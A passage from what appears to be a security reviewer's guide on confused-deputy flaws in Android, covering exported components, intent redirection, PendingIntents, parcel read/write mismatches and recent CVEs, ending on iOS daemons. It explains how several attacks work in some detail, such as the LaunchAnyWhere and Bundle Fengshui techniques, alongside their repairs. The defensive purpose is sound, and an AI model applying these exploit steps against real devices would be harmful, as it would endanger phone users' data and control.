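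Apps from outside Android's shared code accounted for 755 of the 819 paths (92%), but they also made up 1,476 of the 1,750 apps studied. A fairer comparison is paths per app, which was about 0.51 for these apps and 0.23 for apps from the shared code. The difference is in the same direction as in Woodpecker's results, but smaller than the 92% suggests.

### Closing an exposed privilege

If no other app needs a component, the developer should stop exporting it. In Li and colleagues' study, PCLeaks found 848 potential leaks from incoming data in exported components, and 5,540 when it also counted unexported ones, so most of the potential leaks were in components that other apps could not reach directly. A developer can also split a component. Samsung's receiver had to accept the first reset message from another app, but the second came from within its own app and could have gone to a separate,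 unexported component. This protection fails if another part of the app forwards outside intents to the unexported component.

A component that only the same company's apps need can require a signature permission, but the developer has to define the permission at the signature level. Deng and colleagues found a game assistant, pre-installed on hundreds of millions of phones, that protected its provider with custom permissions but defined them as normal, so any app could obtain them. The provider also required a password, but it was the same on every phone and anyone could find it in the app's code. An attacker could use the provider to record that the user had accepted a privacy agreement.

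Signature permissions are also less useful when several companies supply a phone's apps. On the Infinix SMART8, Diallo and colleagues found that Infinix had signed 68% of the system apps, Google 20% and other companies most of the rest. About 1% had Android's default certificate. If this is the test certificate whose private key Google publishes with Android's source code, an attacker could sign an app with that key and obtain any signature permissions those apps define.

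Developers sometimes protect one operation and forget to protect another. Deng and colleagues describe a messaging app whose provider required a permission to read texts but none to change them. The provider's code allowed only synchronisation programs to make some changes, but any app could claim to be one by adding a label to its request. The researchers used this to rewrite a stored text.

Such ineffective checks were common. Of the 10,950 checks that Deng and colleagues examined, 2,347 relied on information that did not establish the caller's authority. These are some of the main types:

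| What the app checks | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|
| Part of the caller's package name | An attacker can include the expected text in its own app's name |
| A complete package name on a list of trusted apps | An attacker can use the name if the trusted app is not installed |
| A name or label supplied in the request | The caller can write anything |
| A fixed password in the code | Anyone can extract it from the app |
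| Whether the app itself has a permission | The result does not depend on the caller |

One pre-installed voice assistant accepted commands if the request was labelled as coming from a linked device and the caller was on a list of trusted apps. A caller that wasn't on the list could supply its own name as the one to trust, so any app could instruct the assistant, including to control a vehicle or send personal messages. Deng and colleagues recommend checking the user ID that Binder reports, the caller's signing certificate or a permission that matches the operation.

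One test of how much the quality of checks matters used 500 paths, 250 of them vulnerable. The full version of Callix found 230 of the vulnerable paths. A version without rules for judging whether a check was adequate found only 141 because it tended to treat any check as sufficient, and a reviewer who does the same will miss similar flaws.

A service should run even a reliable check on every request, rather than only when an app connects. When an app connects, Android calls the service's `onBind()` method, which returns an object through which the app makes its requests. Android Developers' *Android intent and component security best practices*, a guide for AI coding agents, warns against checking the caller's signature in `onBind()`, because Android caches the returned object and later connections can bypass the check. A code sample in Google's guidance on exported components appears to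 conflict with this warning, since it checks a permission just before returning the object.

A broadcast receiver can't use `getCallingUid()` to identify the sender, because the call returns the receiver's own user ID. If the code accepts requests from its own app, it will accept every broadcast. The guide recommends a signature permission for custom broadcasts. For system events, such as startup finishing, Android prevents ordinary apps from broadcasting the official message. The receiver should still check which message it received, because another app can send a different one directly to an exported receiver.

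Android 12 made accidental exposure less likely. An app written for that version or later must state whether it exports each activity, service or receiver that declares which intents it answers. Without these declarations, the app will not install, according to *Apps targeting Android 12 or higher must explicitly declare the android:exported attribute*, a bug report for the Qt app-development toolkit. But a developer can meet this requirement by writing `true` without adding any protection. Callix examined only providers whose manifests explicitly set this attribute to `true`, so the requirement would not have prevented any of the 819 paths Callix reported.

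## Checking apps that forward another app's intents

Other apps can still reach a private (unexported) component if an exported component in the same app accepts their intents and forwards them under the app's own identity. This flaw is called intent redirection. Google's developer guide *Intent redirection* uses the term whenever an attacker controls all or part of an intent that a vulnerable app uses to launch a component.

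### How a forwarded intent opens private components and files

An intent can carry extra data, including a second intent. A login screen, for example, might receive the intent for the screen it should open once the user has logged in. An attacker can abuse this arrangement as follows:

1. A malicious app creates an inner intent that names a private component of the target app.
2. It puts the inner intent inside an outer one and sends the outer intent to an exported component of the target app.
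3. The exported component takes out the inner intent and launches it, for example with `startActivity()`.
4. Android checks the calling identity, which is now the target app's own, and opens the private component.

Android would have blocked the malicious app from opening the component directly. The attacker also chooses the arguments, and developers often write private components assuming that every message comes from their own app. The inner intent can also arrive as text that the target app converts into an intent.

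Redirection can also expose private files. When a mail app lets an image viewer read one attachment, it sends an intent with the attachment's address (a content URI) and a flag that grants the receiver access. An attacker can prepare an inner intent addressed to the attacker's own app, with the address of one of the target app's private files and the grant flag set. When the target app forwards this intent, Android treats the grant as the target app's decision. Like Hardy's compiler, the target app uses its own authority on a file that someone else named. The content provider that holds the file must allow such grants, but it does not have to be exported.

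The attack may work even if the target app doesn't launch anything. Google's *Remediation for Intent Redirection Vulnerability* also warns against passing an untrusted intent to `setResult()`, which returns data to the app that opened a screen. If the target app returns the attacker's intent with the grant flags still set, the attacker can gain access to the file.

A forwarder with more authority can do more damage. Advania, an IT company, found one in Samsung's Dual Messenger, a pre-installed app that ran as Android's system user. An app running as that user can place calls without the phone owner's consent and open any activity, exported or not. Two of Dual Messenger's exported activities launched whatever intent another app gave them, after checking only that it was not empty. Advania could install apps without the owner's consent by directing the intent at an internal activity of Android's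 package installer. The attack worked only if the owner had turned on Dual Messenger for at least one app. Samsung fixed the flaw but left the version number unchanged, as happened with the factory-testing app that CERT Polska reported.

### The EngageSDK flaw

In April 2026, Microsoft published details of an intent redirection flaw in EngageSDK, a library that apps use to handle messages and push notifications. The library added an exported activity, `MTCommonActivity`, to every app that used it. The activity appeared only in the merged manifest, so developers could easily miss it.

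The activity read text from any intent it received. If the text contained a certain field, the library converted that field into a new intent and launched it. The conversion function handled two intents. It removed the target component from one, so Android would have had to find a suitable recipient, which Microsoft considers a minimal risk. But the function returned the other intent, which still named a specific component. A reviewer could easily see the line that removed the target and conclude that the code was safe, so it is important to trace the specific intent that the app sends.

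The library also converted the text with the `URI_ALLOW_UNSAFE` option, which let the text set grant flags. A malicious app could use these flags to get read and write access to the target app's private data through content providers that were not exported. Another flag made this access persist until the target app revoked it.

The affected apps had more than 50 million installations in total, of which more than 30 million were of cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed a malicious app on the same phone, and neither Microsoft nor EngageLab, which makes the library, knows of any real attack. Microsoft reports that all the vulnerable apps it detected have been removed from Google Play, and that Android has updated its automatic protections to cover users who had already installed one.

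The two companies' timelines differ slightly. Microsoft says it reported the flaw to EngageLab in April 2025 and took it to Google's Android security team in May. EngageLab says it first heard of the flaw in May, through Google's review process. It released version 5.2.0 on September 26 and asked for a new evaluation, but an October review found that more work was needed. Version 5.2.1, released on November 3, stopped exporting the activity, which meant changing one word in the manifest from `true` to `false`. EngageLab also added checks on incoming intents.

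In February 2026, EngageLab reminded developers to upgrade. A fix in a library reaches users only after each app's developer rebuilds the app with the new version and publishes it. EngageLab advises developers to check the merged manifest again after rebuilding to confirm that the activity is no longer exported.

### Requests passed on to a system app

An app can also act as a deputy for another app without forwarding its intent. *Security Testing of Second Order Permission Re-delegation Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (Demissie and Ceccato, 2020) gives the example of a telephony app that has permission to place calls. One of its exported activities accepts a phone number and sends the system's Phone app a new intent to call that number. A malicious app without the permission can therefore place a call by supplying a number.

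They call this second-order permission re-delegation, because the vulnerable app gets a system app to perform the protected action instead of calling a protected function itself. The Phone app can't easily prevent the attack. It can check whether the sender of the last intent has permission to place calls, but that sender is the telephony app, which has that permission. So the telephony app has to check its own caller.

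A search for protected functions misses this flaw because the telephony app's last step is an ordinary call to `startActivity()`, which apps use constantly and usually harmlessly. Whether Android requires a permission depends on the action named in the intent. Demissie and Ceccato's tool therefore works out which action each intent will contain, selects the protected actions, and looks for paths to them from exported components. It then generates test messages, using values from the app's manifest and code, to check whether an attack works without the user touching the screen.

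The researchers ran the tool on more than 10,000 apps that Google Play had listed as top apps in 2015, and on 1,200 others. It flagged 59 apps, of which they could test 47. The tool produced an apparent attack on 30 of these, and a manual check confirmed 27. An attacker could use 11 of the confirmed apps to add a shortcut to the home screen, nine to take a picture, four to place a call and three to ask the user to turn on Bluetooth. An attacker who controlled enough of a shortcut could make it look like a bank's app and have it open a fake login page.

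The 27 vulnerable apps are only about 0.2% of those examined, though Demissie and Ceccato describe the flaw as common. It was more frequent among apps that made the relevant requests. Of the 79 top apps that added shortcuts, 11 (14%) were vulnerable, although four of the 11 have names that suggest a single developer. The tool may have missed some cases, because the researchers had no complete list of protected actions and compiled theirs largely from the apps themselves. Covert, an existing analysis tool, took 84 days to process the same apps and found none of the 27 flaws.

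For phone calls, a simple alternative is to use the action `DIAL` instead of `CALL`, which lets the user decide whether to complete the call.

### Choosing a repair

Google generally advises against forwarding other apps' intents at all. If the forwarding component doesn't need to receive intents from other apps, the developer should stop exporting it, as EngageLab did. This is the most dependable fix because the developer doesn't have to anticipate what an attacker might put in an intent.

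A reviewer can find the places that need repair by searching for calls that send or return an intent and tracing each intent back to its source. Google Play also alerts developers when an app passes an untrusted intent to `startActivity()`, `startService()`, `sendBroadcast()` or `setResult()`, and it removes apps that still have the flaw after a deadline. An alert can point to code that the app loads while running, which a reviewer might not find in the original package.

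If an app has to forward intents, its developer can check who sent them. For activities, Google suggests comparing the package name from `getCallingActivity()` with the expected one. It names two common mistakes:

- **Checking only that `getCallingActivity()` returns something.** This does not establish that the caller is trusted. Google notes that a malicious app can also make the function return nothing, the trick that defeated the camera app's location check.
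- **Misusing `checkCallingPermission()`.** The function does not work in every context. It also reports its answer as a number and does not raise an error, so code that ignores the number will continue even if the caller lacks the permission.

Checking the sender also has a limit, because a trusted app may be forwarding something from an untrusted one. A developer can instead check where the intent will go. `resolveActivity()` returns the component that would handle an intent, and the app can compare that component's package and class names with a short list of approved targets. This stops an attacker from opening other private components, but the intent can still grant access to a file if the approved target belongs to another app, so the developer must check the grant flags too.

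`IntentSanitizer`, a tool in Google's support libraries, combines several of these checks. The developer lists the components, data and types that an intent may contain, and the tool can raise an error if it finds anything else. Listing what to allow is safer than listing what to forbid, since the developer may not think of everything. The list still has to be narrow. *Don't let attackers exploit your Android app via Intents* (Gerlei, 2025) includes a code sample for blocking malformed intents that allows any component. That is reasonable for preventing crashes, but a developer who copied it into a forwarder would let an attacker choose the target.

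Clearing the grant flags is a narrower repair, because it protects files but doesn't prevent an attacker from opening private components. Google lists four flags to check or clear, which cover reading, writing, persistent access and access to every address with the same prefix. A code change in the e Foundation's copy of Android shows that Android's developers made a similar repair in AccountManager, where the system itself forwarded the intents.

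Clearing the flags may not be enough for some intents. According to Google's *Behavior changes* for all apps on Android 17, the system automatically grants the receiver read and write access when an app launches an intent to send a file or capture an image. A forwarder that removes the flags from such an intent could still give the receiver access to a file. Google plans to change this in Android 18. Until then, a forwarder is safer rejecting these intents or checking which file they refer to.

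Apps that convert text into intents need extra care because the text may come from a web page. Many apps display web pages inside their own screens, and some turn certain links into intents. Gerlei recommends building a simple new intent from the link's address instead of letting the link specify a complete one. If the app needs to convert the whole link, it should clear both the component and the selector, another field that can point to a private component. Before launching the intent, it should confirm that the resulting target is exported.

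### PendingIntents as a repair and as a risk

Google's other suggestion is to replace the inner intent with a PendingIntent, a token that lets its holder trigger an intent with the identity and permissions of the app that created the token. The requesting app creates the token, and the forwarder only triggers it. If a malicious app creates a token for another app's private component, Android checks the malicious app's identity and blocks the request. This fix is the closest to Hardy's capabilities because the forwarder doesn't have to use its own authority.

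But a token that carries its creator's authority can turn the creator into a deputy. Suppose a messaging app creates a mutable token and leaves some fields of the intent empty, such as the action or the app that should receive it. Whoever holds the token can fill in those fields, and Android will run the result as the messaging app. An attacker who holds the token doesn't need to find an exported component. Google's *Pending intents* recommends making tokens immutable so that a malicious app cannot fill in the empty fields.

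A second risk arises when the intent in the token is implicit, meaning it describes an action without naming a component. *Ghera* (2017), a collection of small vulnerable apps for testing security tools, includes a case in which a component with a higher priority receives the intent instead of the one the developer meant. Google's *Remediation for Implicit PendingIntent Vulnerability* lists theft of private data and privilege escalation among the possible results. Developers can fix the problem by naming the component in the intent.

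These mistakes have been common. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) cites an earlier tool, PITracker, which identified 72 published vulnerabilities involving PendingIntents in 2020 and 2021 alone. It also found 2,939 vulnerable PendingIntent objects in Android's open-source code. Tokens routinely leave the apps that create them, because every notification a user can tap must contain one.

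Android has gradually made the unsafe choices harder. Up to Android 11, tokens were mutable unless the developer chose otherwise. From Android 12, developers have to state whether a token is mutable. In apps written for Android 14 or later, creating a token that is both mutable and implicit causes an error, but developers can bypass the check with a special flag, which reviewers should look for.

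Making a token immutable prevents others from changing what it does, but doesn't limit who may hold or present it. A token shows which app created it, so an app that receives one might accept it as proof that the sender is the app that created it. An attacker who obtained another app's token could then impersonate that app. The 2026 paper describes such attacks on the way some libraries authenticate apps.

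### What Android detects and blocks

Android 12 introduced a debugging feature that can detect some redirections during testing, but it does not protect users. Developers of apps written for that version or later can have the system report when their app extracts an intent from another intent's extra data and immediately launches it.

Android 16 was the first version to block redirections by default. The protection applies to all apps that run on it, including those written for older versions. Wu explains how it works in *Add new API to allow app to opt out Intent Redirect Prevention*, a change to Android's source code. When an app receives an intent that contains another intent, the system attaches a token to the inner intent that identifies its creator. If the receiving app then launches the inner intent, Android checks whether the creator could have opened the same target and had access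 to any files the intent would share. Android blocks the launch if either check fails or if the token is missing or invalid.

The usual check on the forwarding app still applies, so a launch succeeds only if both apps are allowed to make it. This is a form of privilege reduction, limited to a single intent. In the four-step attack above, Android would now block the last step, because the malicious app isn't allowed to open the private component.

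At first, Android's protection only logged suspected redirections. OmniROM's *Abort or throw SecurityException if intent redirect detected*, a copy of a later change, makes the protection stop the launch, but only when certain system settings are on. A reviewer of a manufacturer's version of Android should therefore test that a redirection fails. The protection could also block legitimate launches. Wu's *Handling intent whose nested intent keys not collected case* describes privileged apps that used hidden functions to send intents without recording the inner ones, so the inner intents had no token and would not launch.

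If the protection causes compatibility problems, an app can exempt an inner intent by calling `removeLaunchSecurityProtection()` on it before launching it. Developers who build with older tools can call the function by looking up its name while the app runs, although Google advises against this. A reviewer should search for the name both as a direct call and as a string. Any exempted intent needs the same checks as on older phones.

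Google describes the protection as covering intents nested in another intent's extra data. EngageSDK received text and created the intent itself, so the protection as described would probably not have stopped that attack. It would probably not stop second-order re-delegation either, because the vulnerable app creates the final intent.

Android 16 has another feature, Safer Intents, which developers must turn on for now but which Google plans to make the default in a later version. When it is on, Android rejects an intent from another app if it names a component but doesn't match the kinds of intent that component declares it can handle. Gerlei gives the example of an app whose public and private receivers share code. Without this check, an attacker can send the private action to the public receiver, and the shared code carries it out. Gerlei calls this problem fully mitigated in Android 16,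 but that is true only for apps that have turned the feature on. The feature also doesn't apply to intents within a single app, so it would not stop a forwarder from opening its own private components.

The main change in Android 17 further restricts apps that open screens while in the background. Google's *Behavior changes* for apps written for that version presents the stricter rules as a defence against several attacks, including confused-deputy attacks. The rules now also cover IntentSender, the object underlying a PendingIntent. Developers who used to allow background launches in general should now allow them only when the calling app is visible. This makes it harder for a hidden app that holds a token to put a screen in front of the user.

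Redirection still affects even Google's own apps. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (2026) lists an activity in the Play Store app that forwards an address chosen by the caller from the Play Store's own process without adequate validation. Google's fix takes effect only when a particular setting is on.

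## Checking system services that act for apps

Redirecting an intent does more damage when the operating system launches it. An ordinary app that forwards another app's intent exposes only what it can reach itself, but Android's Settings app runs as the system user (user ID 1000), so it can open any activity on the phone. Samsung's Dual Messenger ran as the same user. System services also tend to handle a request in stages, often in different processes or threads. A service may check a request at one stage and act on it at another, and the request or the identity attached to it can change in between.

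### LaunchAnyWhere

On Android 2.3 to 4.3, a malicious app could make Settings open any activity on the phone. Shen (2014), in *launchAnyWhere*, an analysis for the security firm 360, traced the flaw to the way Android adds online accounts. An app can offer its own type of account, such as an account with a mail service. To do so, it includes an authenticator, a component that logs the user in on the app's own screen. Adding an account works as follows:

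1. An app asks AccountManagerService, a system service, to add an account of a certain type.
2. The service finds the authenticator for that type and passes on the request.
3. The authenticator returns an intent, which is supposed to open its login screen.
4. The service sends the intent to the app that asked for the account, and Android's own code inside that app launches it.

The authenticator could name any component in the intent. The launch then ran under the identity of the app that had asked for the account, although that app's developer had no control over it. When that app was Settings, Android treated the launch as a request from the system user and allowed it.

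Settings exported a screen that began adding an account of whatever type the caller named, so a malicious app could register an authenticator and then open this screen itself, without waiting for the user to add an account. In Shen's main example, the attacker's intent opened the Settings screen for choosing a new PIN, with an option set to skip the check for the old one. Other intents opened private browser screens inside WeChat and Alipay, with content the attacker supplied.

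In Android 4.4, Google fixed the flaw by adding a check to AccountManagerService. When an authenticator returned an intent, the service looked up the activity that the intent would open, compared the signing certificate of that activity's app with the authenticator's, and raised an error if they differed. The service identified the authenticator correctly because it took the user ID from Binder.

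Settings had another flaw in the same process. When it asked an authenticator to add an account, it also sent an improperly created PendingIntent. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2014), a malicious authenticator on versions before Android 5.0 could use this PendingIntent to send a broadcast as the system user, with any component and action it chose. Checking the returned intent could not prevent this, because Settings had already passed on its authority in the request. A reviewer therefore has to check what a privileged component sends to apps as well as what it accepts from them.

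### Why the check failed for years

AccountManagerService and Settings run in different processes. Android sends data between processes by packing it into a parcel, a sequence of bytes. An authenticator's answer is a bundle, a set of named entries, one of which holds the intent. The service unpacks the bundle, checks the intent, packs the bundle again and sends it to Settings. Settings then unpacks the bundle a second time and launches the intent it finds.

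This leaves a gap between the check and the use, which security researchers call "time of check to time of use". The check protects the user only if Settings reads the same intent that the service checked.

Each class whose objects can be sent in a parcel has one method that writes them and another that reads them. Programmers often write both by hand, and the two do not always match. *Bundle Fengshui*, a tutorial on these flaws, gives the example of a small class that holds an array of bytes. Its writing method writes the array's length and then the array, which begins with its own length. For an empty array, this produces two zeros, or eight bytes. The reading method stops after the first zero, so it reads only four bytes.

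Before Android 13, a bundle did not mark where such an object ended, so the next entry began wherever the last read had stopped. An attacker could write the first parcel by hand, with only one zero for the object, and the service would read it without error. When the service packed the bundle again, the class wrote both zeros, which moved everything after them four bytes along. The table shows both readings, counting from the start of the object's data.

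| Bytes | First reading, by the service | Second reading, by Settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Object: length zero | Object: length zero |
| 4–7 | Next entry: length of its name | The extra zero, read as the length of an empty name |
| 8–11 | The name | The old name length, read as the end of the empty name |
| 12–15 | Type of value: byte array | The old name, read as the type "long number" |
| 16–19 | Length of the array | The old type, read as half of the number |
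| 20–23 | Start of the array's contents | The old array length, read as the other half |
| 24 onwards | More of the array's contents | The array's contents, read as a new entry |

The service reads a byte array, which passes its check. Settings then reads an additional entry where the array was. In the tutorial, this entry is harmless text, but in an attack on AccountManagerService it is an intent.

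*Android parcels*, a 2022 Black Hat Europe talk by Ke, Rufino and other Google engineers, dates the first report of such a mismatch to September 2014. The researcher Michał Bednarski reported it weeks after 360 published its analysis of the original flaw. Google had since received 28 reports of exploitable mismatches, and malware had used the technique to install apps silently. Google rates these flaws as high severity because an attacker who can launch any activity as Settings can install an app or reset the lock-screen password.

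The patches for these flaws showed the coding mistakes but not why they mattered for security. *Bundle风水* (heeeeen, 2018) lists seven that Google disclosed between October 2017 and May 2018. A typical mistake was to write a field as a long integer and read it back as an ordinary one. The discoverer had published no explanation, and heeeeen worked out the attack from a hint in another company's alert, which mentioned getting past the LaunchAnyWhere patch. A reviewer who finds a mismatch between how a class writes and reads its data should therefore not dismiss it as an ordinary bug just because the class holds nothing sensitive.

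### The 2022 hardening

Google could correct each mismatched class, but Ke and colleagues concluded that this did not scale. It could also repair AccountManagerService, which now packs and unpacks the bundle once more before passing it on and rejects it if the intent changes. This protects one service, while other code that checks a bundle and forwards it remains exposed. Google therefore also changed the bundle itself, starting with Android 13:

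- **Length prefixes.** Before each entry of a complex type, the bundle now records how many bytes the entry occupies. If a class reads too little or too much, the next entry still starts in the right place.
- **Delayed unpacking.** Previously, reading any entry made Android unpack all of them. Android now unpacks a complex entry only when code asks for it, and copies unopened entries byte for byte when it sends the bundle on.

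Google also added functions that require the caller to name the class it expects, so that Android can refuse anything else before unpacking it. Android's code called the older functions in more than 600 places, and engineers used an automatic code checker to help convert these calls. System services can also now check that they have read a parcel to the end. Ke and colleagues call this a weak protection, but it does reveal mismatches.

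Length prefixes in bundles do not protect data that travels outside a bundle. Bednarski showed this with CVE-2021-0928, a flaw in a test version of Android 12. When Android delivers a broadcast, it sends the receiving app the intent, followed by a description of that app, including where to load its code from. The attacker's intent caused an error that made the receiving app stop reading the intent too early. The app then read the description from bytes inside the attacker's intent and loaded the attacker's code. Google fixed the flaw before the final release. Its engineers considered adding a length to every value sent between processes, but decided this would break compatibility and slow phones down.

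### Ways round the hardening

The function in AccountManagerService that simulates the second unpacking, `checkKeyIntentParceledCorrectly()`, itself needed several fixes. OSV's *ASB-A-265015796* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a logic error that let an attacker bypass the check and launch any activity from Settings. Google patched the error in June 2023. In December it patched CVE-2023-45777, which NVD's *CVE-2023-45777 Detail* describes as a way to launch activities with system privileges.

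In CVE-2023-45777, the check itself changed the data. The service simulated the second unpacking, then read the intent from the bundle without specifying the class it expected, so an attacker could put a different kind of object there. Unpacking this object ran code that wrote a zero over part of a neighbouring entry, which the service had not unpacked and would later copy byte for byte. Settings therefore received a different bundle from the one in the simulation. The known attack relied on a class in Samsung's software, so it did not work on unmodified Android.

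The fix was one line of code that named the expected class. Google had made this fix earlier in 2023 to stop the same attack, but removed it while patching a related flaw. Anyone who edits a check like this should rerun the attacks that earlier patches were meant to stop.

OSV's *ASB-A-349780950* (2024) covers a later repair to `checkKeyIntent()`, the function that checks where the intent leads. The flaw allowed an attacker to install an unknown app, and Google attributed it to "a confused deputy". In January 2025, Google patched another way to bypass the mismatch protection, which affected Android 12 to 15, according to OSV's *ASB-A-360846772* (2025).

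The same problem appeared outside AccountManagerService. Settings lets an app supply its own screen for restricting what other users of the device can do with the app, and `assertSafeToStartCustomActivity()` checks the intent for that screen. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48535* (2025) describes a mismatch that allowed an attacker to bypass this check and launch any activity. The flaw affected Android 13 to 16, all of which already had the new kind of bundle.

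New mismatches keep appearing. *Fragile Deliveries* (2026) reports 36 distinct mismatches in 324 phone software images, as well as malformed parcels that crash apps. Vendors had confirmed ten of the study's findings overall. *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* found a class in Android 17's Settings that writes its fields in one order and reads them in another. A newer defence, `PARCEL_HARDENING`, was active on the test phone only for apps written for Android 17 or later. The test confirmed the mismatch but not a complete attack, and length prefixes should limit what an attacker could do with it.

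### When the same intent leads somewhere else

Even if Settings receives exactly the intent that the service checked, the intent may open a different activity. An intent that only describes an action has no fixed target. The service looks up which component would handle it, checks that component and launches the intent, and Android then repeats the lookup. The second result may differ, for example because an app has switched one of its own components on or off in the meantime.

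*Dead Made Alive Again* (Qidan He, 2025), a talk at the security conference DEF CON 33, presented BadResolve, an attack on this kind of check. The attack let an app with no permissions launch protected activities on every version of Android up to 16. Google confirmed and patched the flaws. An earlier talk, *BadResolve*, describes the attack as a race between the check, made with `resolveActivity()`, and the launch. Attackers often lose such races, but Qidan He reports winning this one every time. The possible results included installing apps silently, placing phone calls and changing critical settings.

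Google's sample code for apps that have to forward intents follows a similar pattern. It checks what `resolveActivity()` returns, then launches the original intent. If that intent doesn't name a component, Android has to find one again at launch. A developer can avoid this second lookup by writing the approved component into the intent before launching it.

Searching for `resolveActivity()` alone would return many harmless results, because a call is dangerous only if an attacker controls the intent and privileged code launches it. Much of the relevant code also belongs to phone manufacturers, who do not publish it. Qidan He combined static analysis with language-model agents to look for candidate flaws in both Android's code and manufacturers' closed code. The agents used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. As with Woodpecker and Callix, a reviewer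 should still try each candidate on a phone.

A reviewer should confirm that a service acts on the same object it checked. In the account process, the service would take the intent out of the authenticator's bundle, check it, fix its target and clear any flags that grant access to files. It would then put this intent into a new bundle and discard the authenticator's. Rehearsing the next unpacking is weaker because the service has to predict correctly what another process will read. Even with a new bundle, the intent must survive another round of packing unchanged, and CVE-2021-0928 shows that it may not.

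It also helps to make the check in the process that launches the intent, just before the launch. However, Settings still has to pack the intent again to send it to the system for launch. The reviewer should follow the intent to the component that opens, and note each place where code unpacks it or looks up its target.

### Losing the caller's identity

A service can also check the right intent against the wrong caller. This happened in CVE-2025-32324, a flaw in Android's `am` command, which starts activities from a command line. AhnLab's *Google Android Family September 2025 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2025) lists it among the high-severity Android framework flaws that Google fixed that month.

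With the command's `start-activity` option, the system launched the activity on the thread that had received the request, so Android read the caller's user ID. With `start-in-vsync`, the system waited for the next screen refresh, so it queued the launch for another thread in `system_server`, the process that runs most of Android's core services. Binder's calling identity does not carry over to queued work, so when the other thread handled the launch, `getCallingUid()` returned 1000, the user ID of `system_server`.

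In a test from Android's debugging shell (user ID 2000), `am start-activity` was blocked from opening an unexported Settings screen, but `am start-in-vsync` opened it. Ordinary apps can also run `am`. The attacker could choose the target but could attach only simple values such as text and numbers. An attempt to silently install an app failed on Android 15 because the installer's screen crashed without a more complex object.

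After Google's fix, the system uses the queue only to wait for the screen refresh. It then launches the activity on the original thread, where the caller's identity is intact.

The repairs to AccountManagerService, including length prefixes and a fixed target, would not have prevented the `start-in-vsync` flaw. AccountManagerService knew which authenticator had sent the intent, but Settings could receive a different intent from the one the service had checked because of a mismatch between writing and reading. The `start-in-vsync` flaw involved no such mismatch, since the identity changed while the intent stayed the same.

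A reviewer should confirm that the service keeps the original caller's identity with the request through every queue. A service can read the calling user ID when the request arrives, store it with the queued work and check permissions against the stored value. Calling `getCallingUid()` later, from the queued code, is a warning sign. The stricter variant of that function would raise an error here instead of letting the service silently approve the request.

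Code can also lose the caller's identity without a queue. The 2026 study of Android 17 found a receiver in a device-management component that required no permission and passed messages to a protected receiver by calling its code directly. Android checks a receiver's permission only when it delivers a broadcast, so it never checked the original sender. The study also describes a SystemUI consent screen for screen recording that takes the caller's name from the incoming intent when it can't otherwise identify the caller. An attacker can put any name in that intent. The evidence for this case comes only from reading the code.

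Even when Binder reliably identifies the calling app, each method has to check that identity. The study found that KeyChainService, which manages certificates, had about 50 methods that other apps could call, and five of them did not check the caller. An app could use those five to list 120 system certificates. The NFC service checked callers in all but two of about 50 methods, and those two accepted forged card data. A reviewer who sampled a few methods in either service would probably conclude that it was safe.

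### Recent entries in Android's bulletins

Google's monthly security bulletins are a good source of recent cases, but their tables are brief. The September 2025 bulletin lists CVE-2025-32326 only as a high-severity elevation of privilege affecting Android 13 to 16 (Android Open Source Project, 2025). Google's description in the separate vulnerability record, reproduced by Exploit Intel (2025), attributes a bypass of an intent security check to "a confused deputy". The flaw was in `AppRestrictionsFragment`, the same part of Settings as the mismatch that Google patched that month.

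A year later, Google patched `assertSafeToStartCustomActivity()` in that file again. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28603* (2026), a copy of Google's record, describes access to private files on Android 14 to 17, again due to a confused deputy. According to Google's descriptions, only CVE-2025-32326 of the three flaws required any action by the user. Repeated patches to one function are a reason to review the whole path around it, including the other screens that launch intents from apps.

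Google used the phrase "confused deputy" for at least six other flaws between March and September 2026:

- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0013* (2026): an app could start any activity under the identity of DocumentsUI, Android's file picker.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0021* (2026): an app could bypass the permission that separates the phone's users from each other, through a function in Settings that checks for that permission.
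- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0008* (2026): an app could gain privileges through code in several places in Android 16.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0098* (2026): an app could get past limits on starting activities, because of a flaw in a function called `getCallingPackageName()`.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28607* (2026): an app in the background could open a screen despite Android's restrictions, including on Android 17.
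- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28624* (2026): an app could read and write files without the proper permissions on Android 16 and 17.

None of these six required any action from the user. The function names suggest that CVE-2026-0021 and CVE-2026-0098 involved mistakes about who was calling, but the descriptions are too short to establish the cause, so a reviewer has to read the patches.

Searching the records for "confused deputy" also misses some relevant flaws. Google described CVE-2023-45777 as a parcel mismatch and CVE-2025-48535 as unsafe deserialization, even though both flaws let an app use the system's authority to launch activities it could not open itself. A reviewer looking for precedents should also search for those terms and for phrases such as "launch arbitrary activities" and "bypass intent security check".

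## Checking system daemons, links and shortcuts on iOS

The four questions for recognising a confused deputy also work on iOS, although apps there have fewer ways to reach one another. The sandbox prevents unrelated apps from communicating through Apple's low-level channels between processes, which serve Apple's own frameworks and system processes, according to OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0078*. An app can still send requests to Apple's daemons, background processes that often have more authority than any app. Apps and web pages can also open another app through a link, and users can run shortcuts that strangers wrote. A reviewer should look for deputies on all three routes.

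### How an app reaches a daemon

An ordinary iOS app can't read the user's calendar directly, so it has to ask the daemon that manages calendars. Deshotels, in *Automated Evaluation of Access Control in the iPhone Operating System*, a 2018 dissertation, explains how such requests work:

1. The daemon registers a name for a Mach port, a queue on which it receives messages.
2. The app asks `launchd`, the process that connects apps to daemons, for the port with that name.
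3. The app calls one of the daemon's methods through XPC, Apple's system for messages between processes. In the object-oriented version, NSXPC, this looks like a call to the app's own code.
4. The daemon runs the method under its own authority and may send back a result.

Three checks can stop an app that should not have access:

| Check | Where the rule is | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | One profile for all third-party apps | A whole port |
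| Connection | The daemon's code | A whole port |
| Method | The daemon's code | A single method |

The sandbox profile lists the ports that third-party apps may connect to, and some entries apply only to apps with a particular entitlement. But the profile can't allow one method on a port and block another. If apps should be able to use nine of a daemon's ten methods, the daemon's code has to protect the tenth. Apple doesn't publish that code, so a reviewer has no single list of the rules.

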